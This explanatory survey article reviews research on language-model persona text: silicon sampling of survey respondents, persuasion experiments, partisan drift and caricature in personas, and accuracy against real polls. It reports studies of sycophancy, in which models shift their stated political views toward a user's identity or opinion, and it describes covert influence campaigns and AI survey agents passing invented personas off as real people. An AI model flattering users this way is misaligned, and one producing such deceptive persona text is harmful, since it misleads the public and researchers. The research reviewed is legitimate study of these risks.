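# Political and Ideological Persona Text Written by Language Models: Survey Research, Persuasion and Misuse

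## What persona text is and what it is used for

Persona text is text that a language model writes in the first person as a particular, usually invented, person, such as a retired teacher or a committed conservative. Language models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of writing to continue or answer a piece of text. Most of the research and concern is about ideologically loaded persona text, which expresses a political, environmental, religious or identity commitment as the speaker's own. Social scientists use such text to simulate survey respondents and to study persuasion. Deceptive campaigns can use it to attribute their messages to invented people.

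Take an invented example. A model receives a short description of a barley farmer in her fifties, along with a question about a carbon tax, and writes:

> I've grown barley in this valley for thirty-one years and I never thought I'd support another tax. But drought took most of the crop in two of the last five summers. If a carbon tax makes the big polluters pay, and the money comes back to families out here, I'll vote for it.

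There is no farmer and no valley. Whether that matters depends on what happens to the statement next.

A political scientist might record the farmer's statement as one survey answer among several thousand. The farmer is then a simulated respondent, a persona-prompted model whose answers researchers openly use to estimate what real people would say. Using many simulated respondents in place of a human sample, or alongside one, is called silicon sampling. An experimenter might instead show the statement to volunteers, labelled as written by an AI system, and ask their opinion of the tax before and after they read it. Or someone might post it beneath a news story, under a made-up name and a photograph of a woman on a tractor. The statement is then synthetic opinion, which means machine-written or simulated views presented as those of real people. An organisation that secretly does this with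 hundreds of invented farmers is running a covert influence campaign, an organised effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Enough synthetic opinion in one place can create a false consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts that are not independent people.

Persona text is used for simulation, persuasion and impersonation, but these uses do not always occur together. A statement labelled as AI-written can still persuade people. AI survey agents, which are programs that fill in surveys while posing as human participants, impersonate people without trying to persuade them. Simulated answers can also become deceptive, with no change to the text, if someone publishes the results of a silicon sample as a poll of real farmers.

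The deception therefore lies in how people present the text. A reader who believes the farmer is real takes from her statement both an argument for charging polluters and returning the money, and testimony that at least one barley grower who dislikes taxes now supports this one. The quality of the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the testimony is worthless if the grower does not exist. If a real farmer with that history asked a model to put her views into words, then approved and signed the result, the text could be identical and the testimony would be true. So even a perfect detector of machine-written prose could not reliably identify deception.

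Some experiments don't tell readers that AI wrote the messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, asked readers of messages about an assault weapons ban to guess who had written them, and 94.4% of those who had read an AI message guessed that a human had. Leaving off the label lets researchers measure the effect of the words without the influence of readers' feelings about AI. It also leaves most readers with a false belief about the author, so consent and what participants learn afterwards are especially important in judging such studies.

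### The model's persona and the user's description

A persona prompt describes the person a model should play, as in "You are a barley farmer." It is easily confused with a description of the user, such as "I am a barley farmer." A sensible reply to the farmer would address her concerns without pretending to share her life. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction to divide the research literature into role-playing, where the model has a persona, and personalisation, where the model adapts to the user's persona. Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a model shifts its stated views towards those it attributes to the user. Persona prompts and user descriptions are both inputs to a model, unlike finished text that someone publishes as a person's own.

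Models do not always respond differently when a prompt tells them to play a person and when it describes the user as that person. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models policy statements from a German voting-advice tool. They added the party, age, gender and education of leading members of parliament, once as a description of the user ("I am") and once as a role for the model ("You are"). They expected a model playing a politician to drop its own leanings, and a model talking to that politician to keep some of them. They found no notable difference between the two, and suggested that the shifts in the models' answers looked more like adaptation to context than flattery.

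Newer models show more of a gap between playing a role and answering a user who claims that role. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on questions from a long-running German survey of environmental awareness. It scored the answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs, and measured how far six professional roles moved each model from its usual position. GPT-5.2 moved 1.28 points on average when it played the role and 0.74 when the user claimed it. Grok 4.1 moved 2.03 and 1.63 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved less when it played the role (1.68) than when the user claimed it (1.93). Three models are too few to read much into the ordering, but treating the two kinds of prompt as interchangeable is probably risky.

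A model can be given a persona and information about its user at the same time. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) assigned political personas to five models and then varied what the models learned about the user. In three of the five, the assigned persona accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in the political stance of the answers. In all of them, it accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved the model from its starting point. A model playing a conservative therefore starts further to the right but still shifts towards its user about as much as it otherwise would. GPT-4.1 wrote the simulated users' opinions in the first person, so these were also persona text.

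### Where the method came from

The use of invented people in research is older than language models. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to designers and marketers who, starting in the 2000s, built profiles of typical customers from surveys and interviews.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the first-person backstory for language models in *Out of One, Many* and coined the term silicon sampling. They took real participants in large American surveys and turned each one's recorded answers into a few plain sentences, starting with "I", that gave the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, then completed an unfinished sentence about, for example, how that person had voted. Its answers closely matched the human ones for many groups, and one of the studies cost $29 to run on the model. They end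 by warning that models that imitate particular groups this closely could also help people target those groups with misinformation, manipulation and fraud.

GPT-3 only continued the text it was given, so the "I" in a backstory was the persona the model took on. In a present-day chat system, the same sentences would normally describe the user. First-person wording therefore does not reliably show whether a study tested a model speaking as a persona or a model responding to a user with that persona.

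Model-written test material has a separate origin in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which used language models to write statements and biographies of invented users for testing other models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reused three of the resulting question sets, on language research, philosophy and a political typology quiz. In all three, the persona belongs to the user, whose views are given in the prompt, and the test is whether the model repeats those views.

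*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) continues that line of work at a larger scale, placing 2,700 user profiles before unchanged survey questions. Stating the user's political ideology moved the answers towards the user's side, and had a much larger effect than stating race, gender, age or education.

Standards have not kept up with the method's popularity. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to early 2025. Of these, 43% targeted a "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas represented anybody in particular.

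### How a prompt and later training shape the text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Argyle and colleagues illustrate this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "come" is replaced with "eat", "bananas" becomes likely and "home" does not. A persona prompt shifts the probabilities in the same way, over a longer stretch of text. Once the text mentions a barley farmer and two droughts, some opinions and turns of phrase become more probable and others less so.

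Because the model samples its answers from a probability distribution, the same farmer persona may oppose the tax on the next run. A single answer is weak evidence, so researchers look at the spread of answers over many runs and many personas.

Silicon sampling rests on a further step. Write V for a vote or opinion and B for a person's background. The overall level of support is then an average across backgrounds:

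P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

P(V | B) is how people of a given background answer, and P(B) is how common that background is. P(B) is wrong in internet text because the people who write online are not representative of voters. Suppose a model has 60% of city people and 30% of country people supporting the tax. If 90% of its simulated people are from cities, it will estimate support at 57%. Drawing the backgrounds from a representative survey, in which perhaps 70% live in cities, lowers the estimate to 51%. This corrects only the mix of backgrounds, so the estimate will still be wrong if the model is wrong about what country people think.

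One reason persona text might be wrong is post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (a "base" model) into a helpful assistant, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, argue that post-training tends to replace the many voices a model learned from its original text with a single voice that is liberal, professional and cautious. They instead had base models answer open-ended interview questions until each invented person had a life story, which averaged about 2,500 tokens. But base models can contradict themselves, for example by giving a speaker who has never left California a job in another state, and can insert stray computer code into an answer, so a second model checked each reply and discarded the incoherent ones.

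Post-training can also make a model more likely to repeat its user's opinions. Wei and colleagues found that a version of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions did this 26% more often than the base model, although a short round of extra training on suitable examples reduced the tendency. How post-training changes a model depends on what it rewards. Some researchers try to make models more persuasive by using a reward model, which is trained to score candidate replies, in this case by how much each is expected to change a reader's opinion.

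### What a persuasive effect measures

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to read the farmer's statement and another 1,000 to read something unrelated, then ask everyone to rate the carbon tax from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between people randomly assigned to a message and a control group. If the farmer's readers average 53 and the others 50, the effect is three percentage points. Because the groups were assigned randomly, they should differ on average only in what they read, and anything that affects everybody, such as that morning's news, cancels out. A three-point effect could mean that every reader moved by three points or that one in ten moved by thirty, so it does not mean that three people in a hundred changed sides.

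*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of conversations with a model this way, using a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The choice of control group matters because a chat may affect people in ways unrelated to its arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group also talked to an AI system, but about a non-political topic.

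Bai and colleagues found that written messages had an effect of about three points across four policies, including a carbon tax, among 1,610 Americans. This is only a rough guide to how persuasive the farmer's statement might be. In the same project's experiments on smoking and gun control, readers judged the AI authors to be more logical and less reliant on stories than the human authors, whereas the farmer's statement is mostly story.

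A shift in opinion also doesn't reliably predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that most increased support for a petition were not systematically the ones that got people to sign.

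### Kinds of evidence

Studies of model output record what models write and how much a persona prompt changes it. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, had six open models produce about a million personas and tracked how the simulated opinions changed as the models filled in more of the detail. Such studies do not test the text on readers, so they cannot show whether it influences them. Comparisons with real surveys test whether simulated respondents answer questions as their human counterparts do, but only questions that people have also been asked.

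Randomised experiments can establish whether text changes minds among people who agreed to take part. Covert field experiments, in which researchers post persona text to an online forum without telling its members, are closer to ordinary life, but the members have not consented. Observed campaigns show that people have used persona text to deceive, but they have no control group, and their effect on opinion is usually unknown. Case reports, such as those of a disputed public consultation or a simulated poll that newspapers mistook for a real one, can show that something has happened at least once but are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

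## What models produce when given a political or environmental persona

A persona prompt usually gives only a few traits, such as age, job and party. The model fills in the rest from what it has learned about such people and from any leanings it acquired in training. The studies below examine what the model adds. None of them shows an effect on readers.

### When a model writes the persona too

A simulation can use a model for two jobs, inventing the people and answering as them. Most earlier work on bias looked only at the answers. Li and colleagues looked at the inventing, using four types of persona that contain increasing amounts of model-written material:

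- A meta persona has only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from US Census figures on how these occur together. No language model takes part.
- An objective tabular persona adds facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed categories.
- A subjective tabular persona adds political affiliation, leisure interests and similar attributes, which a model fills in freely.
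- A descriptive persona is a free-form portrait that a model writes around the census details.

The researchers drew 1,000 meta personas for each state and had open models, which anyone can download and run, write fuller versions of them. A model then received one persona and one multiple-choice question at a time and chose the answer that seemed to fit the persona.

In one set of simulations, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 presidential election. The meta personas came closest to the real result. Democratic support rose as the model wrote more of each persona, and with descriptive personas the Democrats won every state, although Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 in the real election. The same shift toward the Democrats appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the results of those elections were presumably in the training text. It persisted when one model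 wrote the personas and another answered as them, and when prompts asked for neutrality. The one exception was Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which leaned clearly to the right.

The tone of the personas may explain why extra detail pushes the vote leftward. Li and colleagues scored the text with a sentiment analysis program and found that the language became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the descriptive personas, while hardship was almost absent. They argue that a population of cheerful, emotionally engaged people will give skewed answers, particularly on social issues. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by writing gloomier personas and running the election again.

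The model probably also skews the vote more directly. The subjective template has it fill in each persona's political affiliation, and if it makes too many of them Democrats, that largely determines the vote. In the previous section's formula, P(B) is the mix of backgrounds. The census fixed that mix for age, sex, race and state, and the model determined it for the traits it filled in.

The drift also appeared outside elections. On 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology, adding more model-written detail to personas moved their answers from traditional towards progressive options. Personas more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one without green features, the liberal arts over science and engineering as the more valuable college major, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers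 to these questions, so the results show that the method of writing personas affects the answers, but not which method is most accurate.

Where they did have real results, they used an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − W(p̂, p)

Here p̂ is the simulated distribution of answers, p is the real one, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. W is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the amount moved times the distance it moves. If there are only two options, one step apart, W is the difference between the simulated and real shares for either option. For example, if 70% of simulated voters support a candidate whose real support was 48%, 22% of the voters have to move one step, so W is 0.22 and the score is 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match.

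This measure penalizes large errors only lightly. A poll that missed by 22 points and, in a two-way race, predicted the wrong winner would still get a respectable-sounding 0.78. A simulation that put every state at exactly 50% would score at least 0.9 wherever the real share was between 40% and 60%, despite containing no information about those states. The score also doesn't show the direction of the error, since simulated support of 26% would get 0.78 as well. The election maps therefore show the leftward drift better than the scores do.

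### 200,000 personas on the political compass

Whereas Li and colleagues wanted personas that represented the American public, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) wanted as wide a range of characters as possible for *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They took 200,000 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of synthetic personas that includes a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test as each character. This online quiz uses 62 statements to place people on two axes, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian.

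For every model, most of the personas fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, where many studies have also placed models without a persona. Personas spread out more in larger models. The answers of Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion parameters) covered 14% of the compass, while those of Llama 3.1 70B covered 49%. But coverage counts any occupied part of the compass, however few personas are there, so it can be wide even when most personas are in one quarter.

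Bernardelle and colleagues then added an explicit label to each description. "Right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B an average of 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 points towards authoritarianism, on axes that run from −10 to 10. "Left-libertarian" moved it only 1.0 and 1.9 points the other way. Some of this asymmetry must arise because the model was already in the left-libertarian quarter and had less room to move that way. But three of the four small models moved to the right on economics when given the "left-libertarian" label, Qwen2.5-7B by 2.8 points, and a lack of room does not explain that. One guess is that small models respond mainly to the word "libertarian", which in American politics usually goes with free markets.

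Even without such labels, personas with a historical theme tended to fall to the left of a model's average and business personas to the right. The differences came mainly from a few statements, such as those on regulating corporations and on treating drinking water as a commodity. Some descriptions include political cues, such as one of a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism, so the result does not isolate what models associate with history as an occupation.

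The models had to strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each statement. Bernardelle and colleagues chose this format because their design called for more than 260 million answers, and open-ended ones would have taken too much computing. The format has no neutral option and no room for conditions or reasons. The barley farmer from the previous section, who supports a carbon tax if the money comes back to rural families, would have to tick "agree", and so would an activist who does not care where the money goes. Because the 62 answers are then combined into two coordinates, personas with quite different views can land on the same spot. The answers are also ticks rather than persona text, so they reveal little about how a model would argue for a view in a comment or a letter.

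Rephrasing the prompt also shifted the average position of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.7 points, while changing the order of the four options shifted it by less than 0.1. The shift from rephrasing was much smaller than the effect of the right-authoritarian label, but not much smaller than the leftward economic shift from the left-libertarian label. The quiz may also have been in the models' training data, since it is widely available online.

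### Environmental personas

The political compass offers no real population to compare models with. For environmental attitudes, Kunkel and colleagues could use the answers that 2,552 adults gave to Germany's 2024 environmental awareness survey. They gave the same 17 statements to 31 models, at first without a persona. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs, and only four scored lower on both. The models were therefore somewhat greener than the public by default, but 22 were within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that holds roughly two thirds of the population. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin was clearly related to its scores.

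Models that gave pro-environmental answers did not always give high prices for pollution. When asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros. Germany's environment agency estimates the damage at 300 euros.

Even the default prompt mentioned that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, and it told the model to judge statements by the best information available. That instruction is odd for a statement about a feeling, such as "It makes me happy when people simply try out sustainable lifestyles". A model could treat the statement as a question about whether sustainable living is good, and its answer might then look like emotional concern.

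Kunkel and colleagues tried 11 identities on three of the models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six were roles:

- a sustainability manager
- the chief financial officer of a large corporation
- an employee of a social and environmental justice group
- an economically liberal politician
- a technology start-up founder
- a scientist

The other five were attitude types researchers had found among the survey's respondents: committed, individually sustainable, ambivalent, populist opposition and neoliberal opposition. These five appeared only as descriptions of the user, in the form "I am", so the models themselves were assigned only six of the 11.

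Among the roles, the justice group employee raised both scores in all three models, and the economically liberal politician tended to lower both. The finance chief and the start-up founder scored closer to the default, though often somewhat below it. The two opposition types lowered emotional concern but did not always lower the score for beliefs.

Because the attitude types came from a survey, Kunkel and colleagues could compare the models' answers with the positions of real members of each group. They measured the straight-line distance between the two on a chart with the two scores as its axes. Grok came closest, with an average distance of 1.95 points, followed by Claude with 2.25 and GPT-5.2 with 2.29. These distances are about as large as the average shifts that the roles produced (1.3 to 2.0 points) or larger, so a model can change its answers substantially when given an identity and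 still differ considerably from the people who have it.

### A user's identity and a user's opinion

The descriptions of the attitude types include explicit opinions. The populist opponent, for example, says that the ecological crisis is not that dramatic. A model that adjusts to such a user may be following the stated opinion or inferring what this sort of person thinks, and the two are hard to tell apart. Fu and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them.

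The researchers started with 450 policy dilemmas. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a short, neutral news item with evidence for both sides, then a left-leaning and a right-leaning reaction to it in the first person. The resulting 900 narratives expressed opinions but contained no deliberate clues to the speaker's identity. The researchers read 50 of them and scanned all 900 for words that might reveal an identity. They also used identity profiles of nine groups from a Pew Research Center typology of American voters, such as "Committed Conservatives". Thirteen models commented on the news items after receiving a narrative, a profile, both or neither. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

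Given only a profile, all 13 models moved towards the views they would predict for the group. The profiles could include political details, such as a group's alignment with the Republicans, but none stated the user's view of the issue in question, so the models had to supply it.

Fu and colleagues measured the gap between how far each model moved for right-leaning users and for left-leaning users. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had a gap of 15.8 points when given only the user's identity and −5.2 when given only the user's opinion, meaning it moved away from the stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Across the 13 models, the rankings by identity gap and by opinion gap had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. This figure is imprecise with so few models, but a test that used only stated opinions would have missed how much Kimi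 responds to identity.

When the models received both signals, they shifted less than the sum of the two separate shifts. The combined shift averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5. When the signals conflicted, the models sometimes followed identity over opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right for a Committed Conservative who had just expressed a left-leaning opinion. If the barley farmer were a conservative, such a model might respond to her identity rather than her stated support for the tax.

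Users may also find shifts caused by identity harder to spot. The judges found that when the models had no information about the user, 18% of comments ignored trade-offs and treated one side as the only defensible one. The share rose to 30% with an identity and 38% with an opinion.

These results depend on the judges, two of which were also among the 13 models tested. On a sample of 100 comments that followed both signals, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. The judges agreed least about how far comments had shifted in that combined condition, so the direction of the large effects is more trustworthy than their exact size.

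### How partisan personas rate persuasive messages

A persona can also change how a model reacts to other people's messages. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, had six small open models play a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, and the other half used no persuasion technique. The table gives the estimated average ratings.

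| Persona | Tweets, no technique | Tweets, with technique | News, no technique | News, with technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas' ratings differed by less than 0.1 points for tweets without a technique and by one point for tweets with one. The gap widened because the techniques lowered the left-leaning persona's ratings but did not change the right-leaning persona's. The pattern was similar but weaker for news passages.

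Antelmi and colleagues show that a single word in a prompt can change how a simulated user responds to manipulative content, which matters for anyone who fills an artificial social network with such users. Their results do not show that right-leaning people like propaganda, because they did not ask any people. Their comparison also does not account for which side a message takes, so the personas may have been reacting to the politics of a tweet as much as to its slogans. The ratings measure only what a model says it would endorse, not whether it would be persuaded.

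### Caricature

The right-leaning persona's tolerance of slogans could accurately reflect some voters, or it could be a caricature, which in this research means a persona more typical of its group than real members are. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature by two criteria: a program can tell the persona's text from that of an unspecified "person", and the text exaggerates whatever sets the persona apart.

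To measure exaggeration, they had GPT-4 write forum comments under three conditions: a persona on a topic, a "person" on the same topic, and the persona with no topic at all. They then found the words that best separated the last two sets of comments, and used them to draw a line from language typical of the topic to language typical of the persona. If s is how far along that line a set of comments lies, then:

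exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)) / (s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic))

The score is 0 if the persona writes about the topic as anyone might, and 1 if it writes as though it had been given an identity but no topic. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote mainly about identity.

Among 15 personas, the conservative, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern ones had the highest caricature scores on the forum task. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions did, so researchers can reduce it by making their questions more specific. The measure misses some stereotypes, since women had low scores even though GPT-4's female persona enthused about her new vacuum cleaner. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later compared five models and found a similar flattening in how personas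 describe themselves, with less variety for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas.

A literature review in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes evidence that models sometimes replace the position a prompt asks for with the one stereotypical of the persona's demographic group. This could especially affect personas with views unusual for their group, such as a farmer who supports a carbon tax. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT model's answers remained much less diverse than human ones even when it was given information about an individual's behaviour instead of detailed demographics.

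Cheng and colleagues compared personas with a model's output for an ordinary person, while *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) compared them with the real people they were based on. The study turned respondents to a large 2020 American election survey into personas by converting each answer into a sentence. If a respondent had rated a party or group at 90 or more out of 100, the persona "loved" it, and at 10 or less the persona "hated" it. The personas then rated the two main parties. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points wider than in the respondents' own answers.

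Deleting the love and hate sentences from the prompt brought the gap back to the level in the survey. Virtually every persona still called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean, and this eased only when the researchers also deleted the sentence naming the persona's party. So particular lines in the prompt caused the distortion, even though each was roughly true of the respondent.

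Michailidis and colleagues also placed 500 of these personas on a simulated version of Twitter, where they could repost messages and follow one another. With the full descriptions, almost no personas followed a member of the other party. Without the love, hate and party sentences, cross-party ties became much more common and approached the 21.5% other researchers had found among American legislators on the real Twitter. Deleting the same sentences only from the public profiles that the personas saw of each other had little effect. The division therefore came from how each persona was told to behave. A researcher who had run only the full version could easily have attributed it to the platform.

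Deleting sentences never produced a version of the simulation that matched all the real-world figures. By the time the Democratic personas were following enough Republicans, the gap in party ratings was smaller than in the survey. Legislators are also a poor stand-in for ordinary users.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is salience. A survey makes people take a position on every question without recording how much they care, and a model treats each sentence of a persona as an instruction to follow throughout. As a result, a man who dislikes the other party but rarely thinks about it is simulated as someone who thinks about little else. The exaggeration may also be uneven. They cite *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), which found that models amplify the most prominent traits of the political users they simulate, as evidence that models are more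 likely to caricature right-leaning users than left-leaning ones.

The researchers tested whether adding ordinary interests to a persona would dilute its politics, as it might if salience were the problem. They told half the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but political division stayed the same. As the researchers removed the political sentences, the personas began to divide over soccer as well, though never as sharply as they had over politics.

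## How simulated respondents compare with real survey answers

A simulation that does well on one comparison with real survey answers can do badly on another. For example, it might get the overall percentages right but be wrong about subgroups, individuals or which opinions people tend to hold together.

### The original case

Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 had what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups of people. They set four criteria:

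- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out important facts about the persona, such as its party, from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They gave no pass marks, and asked instead for repeated support across different datasets, measures and groups.

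For their first study, they hired 2,873 people to judge four-word lists describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance would give 33%.

The second study compared votes in three presidential elections. GPT-3 put the Republican share at 39% in 2012, 43% in 2016 and 47% in 2020, while the survey respondents reported 40%, 48% and 41%. Its simulated votes matched the respondents' own votes 85% to 89% of the time. But most of the backstories included party and ideology, which make a strong partisan's vote easy to predict, and GPT-3 got 97% of strong partisans right. For independents who leaned to neither party, it matched only 53% to 62% of votes, not much better than the 50%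 expected from random guessing.

In the third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for simulated and human answers differed by an average of 0.026.

They concluded that researchers could use GPT-3 to test question wordings and look for relationships worth studying before paying for human respondents. They did not claim that it could simulate a specific person. Several of the same researchers later argued in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) that work with language models should stay focused on learning about real people.

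### Early problems with ChatGPT

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 respondents to American election surveys and had it rate parties, religions and other groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings looked reasonable, but the ratings varied too little, and simulated partisans were more hostile to their opponents than real ones. Later papers, such as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), cite the study for this lack of variation.

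The lack of variation is a problem even for planning a study. A researcher using ChatGPT's answers would have calculated that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in party hostility since 2012. The same calculation with the human answers gives a sample almost ten times as large.

The team also used the respondents' characteristics, such as age and education, to predict their ratings. Of the resulting relationships, 48% differed significantly between the human and simulated data, and about a third of those were reversed in direction. The same prompt also gave noticeably different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

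GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 are long out of date, so neither set of results is a good guide to what current models can do. But researchers have found similar problems in much newer models.

### Overall percentages

Some of the most detailed recent comparisons come from Verasight. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulation does not work, but it has published much of its wording and many of its prompts.

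*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared the survey answers of 2,000 American adults with the answers GPT-5.2 gave when simulating each of them. On 52 questions that allowed one answer, the simulated share choosing each option differed from the real share by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model did best on questions that divide the parties, such as whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, where the error was 2.5 points. It was off by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones.

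Verasight then tried to build the strongest simulation it could in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). It took 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions.

The average error fell to 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points for voting intention in congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of Donald Trump, about as close as another real poll of 1,000 people would come. But the simulation missed by 11 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about American strikes in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. The simulation was most accurate where real polls were already plentiful. Pollsters have published thousands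 of results on Trump's approval, and party and ideology predict most people's answers to that question.

Adding simulated respondents barely reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll based on a random sample, the same increase would cut sampling error by about two thirds. A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents is therefore almost useless for judging how far the result is from the truth.

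Adding information about each person does not reliably help either. In an earlier Verasight report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) gave GPT-5 each respondent's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. This version came within one point of the real result on voting intention, but it was the worst of four at predicting Trump's approval and was 11.3 points off on immigration. In the later study, adding recent news made most answers less accurate, because the simulated respondents all moved towards the national opinion implied by the news summary.

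The choice of model can change a simulation's result. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes a simulation of 42,265 voters in a British by-election, based on figures for sex, age, ethnicity and household deprivation. Most models predicted a win for Reform UK, but Labour won easily. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real result, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust.

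Researchers have to make many choices when they simulate survey respondents. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its randomness or reasoning settings, how much demographic detail it receives, and how it is asked to use the answer scales. Researchers can tell which combination works best only if they already have human answers to compare. When they simulate a new survey, they may be tempted to keep the combination that gives the most plausible or convenient result.

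There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which telling the model a person's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 still allows large errors for individual countries, and the results varied a lot between questions.

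### Subgroups

Correct overall percentages can hide large errors about the groups within a population. In a survey of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans about a policy, for example, a simulation that gives everyone their party's majority view could match the overall percentage while missing the disagreement within each party.

| | Real supporters | Simulated supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Democrats | 40 | 50 |
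| 50 Republicans | 10 | 0 |
| All 100 people | 50 | 50 |
| Gap between the parties | 60 points | 100 points |

The simulated total matches the real one exactly because the simulation's errors cancel out. But the simulation leaves out the ten Democrats who oppose the policy and the ten Republicans who support it, who may be the people a campaign or researcher most wants to understand.

Errors can also make the gap between the parties too small. If the simulation had produced 30 Democratic supporters and 20 Republican ones, the total would again be 50, but the gap would shrink to 20 points. This is closer to what Morris and colleagues found in their strongest simulation, where Democrats did not lean far enough left and Republicans did not lean far enough right. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population.

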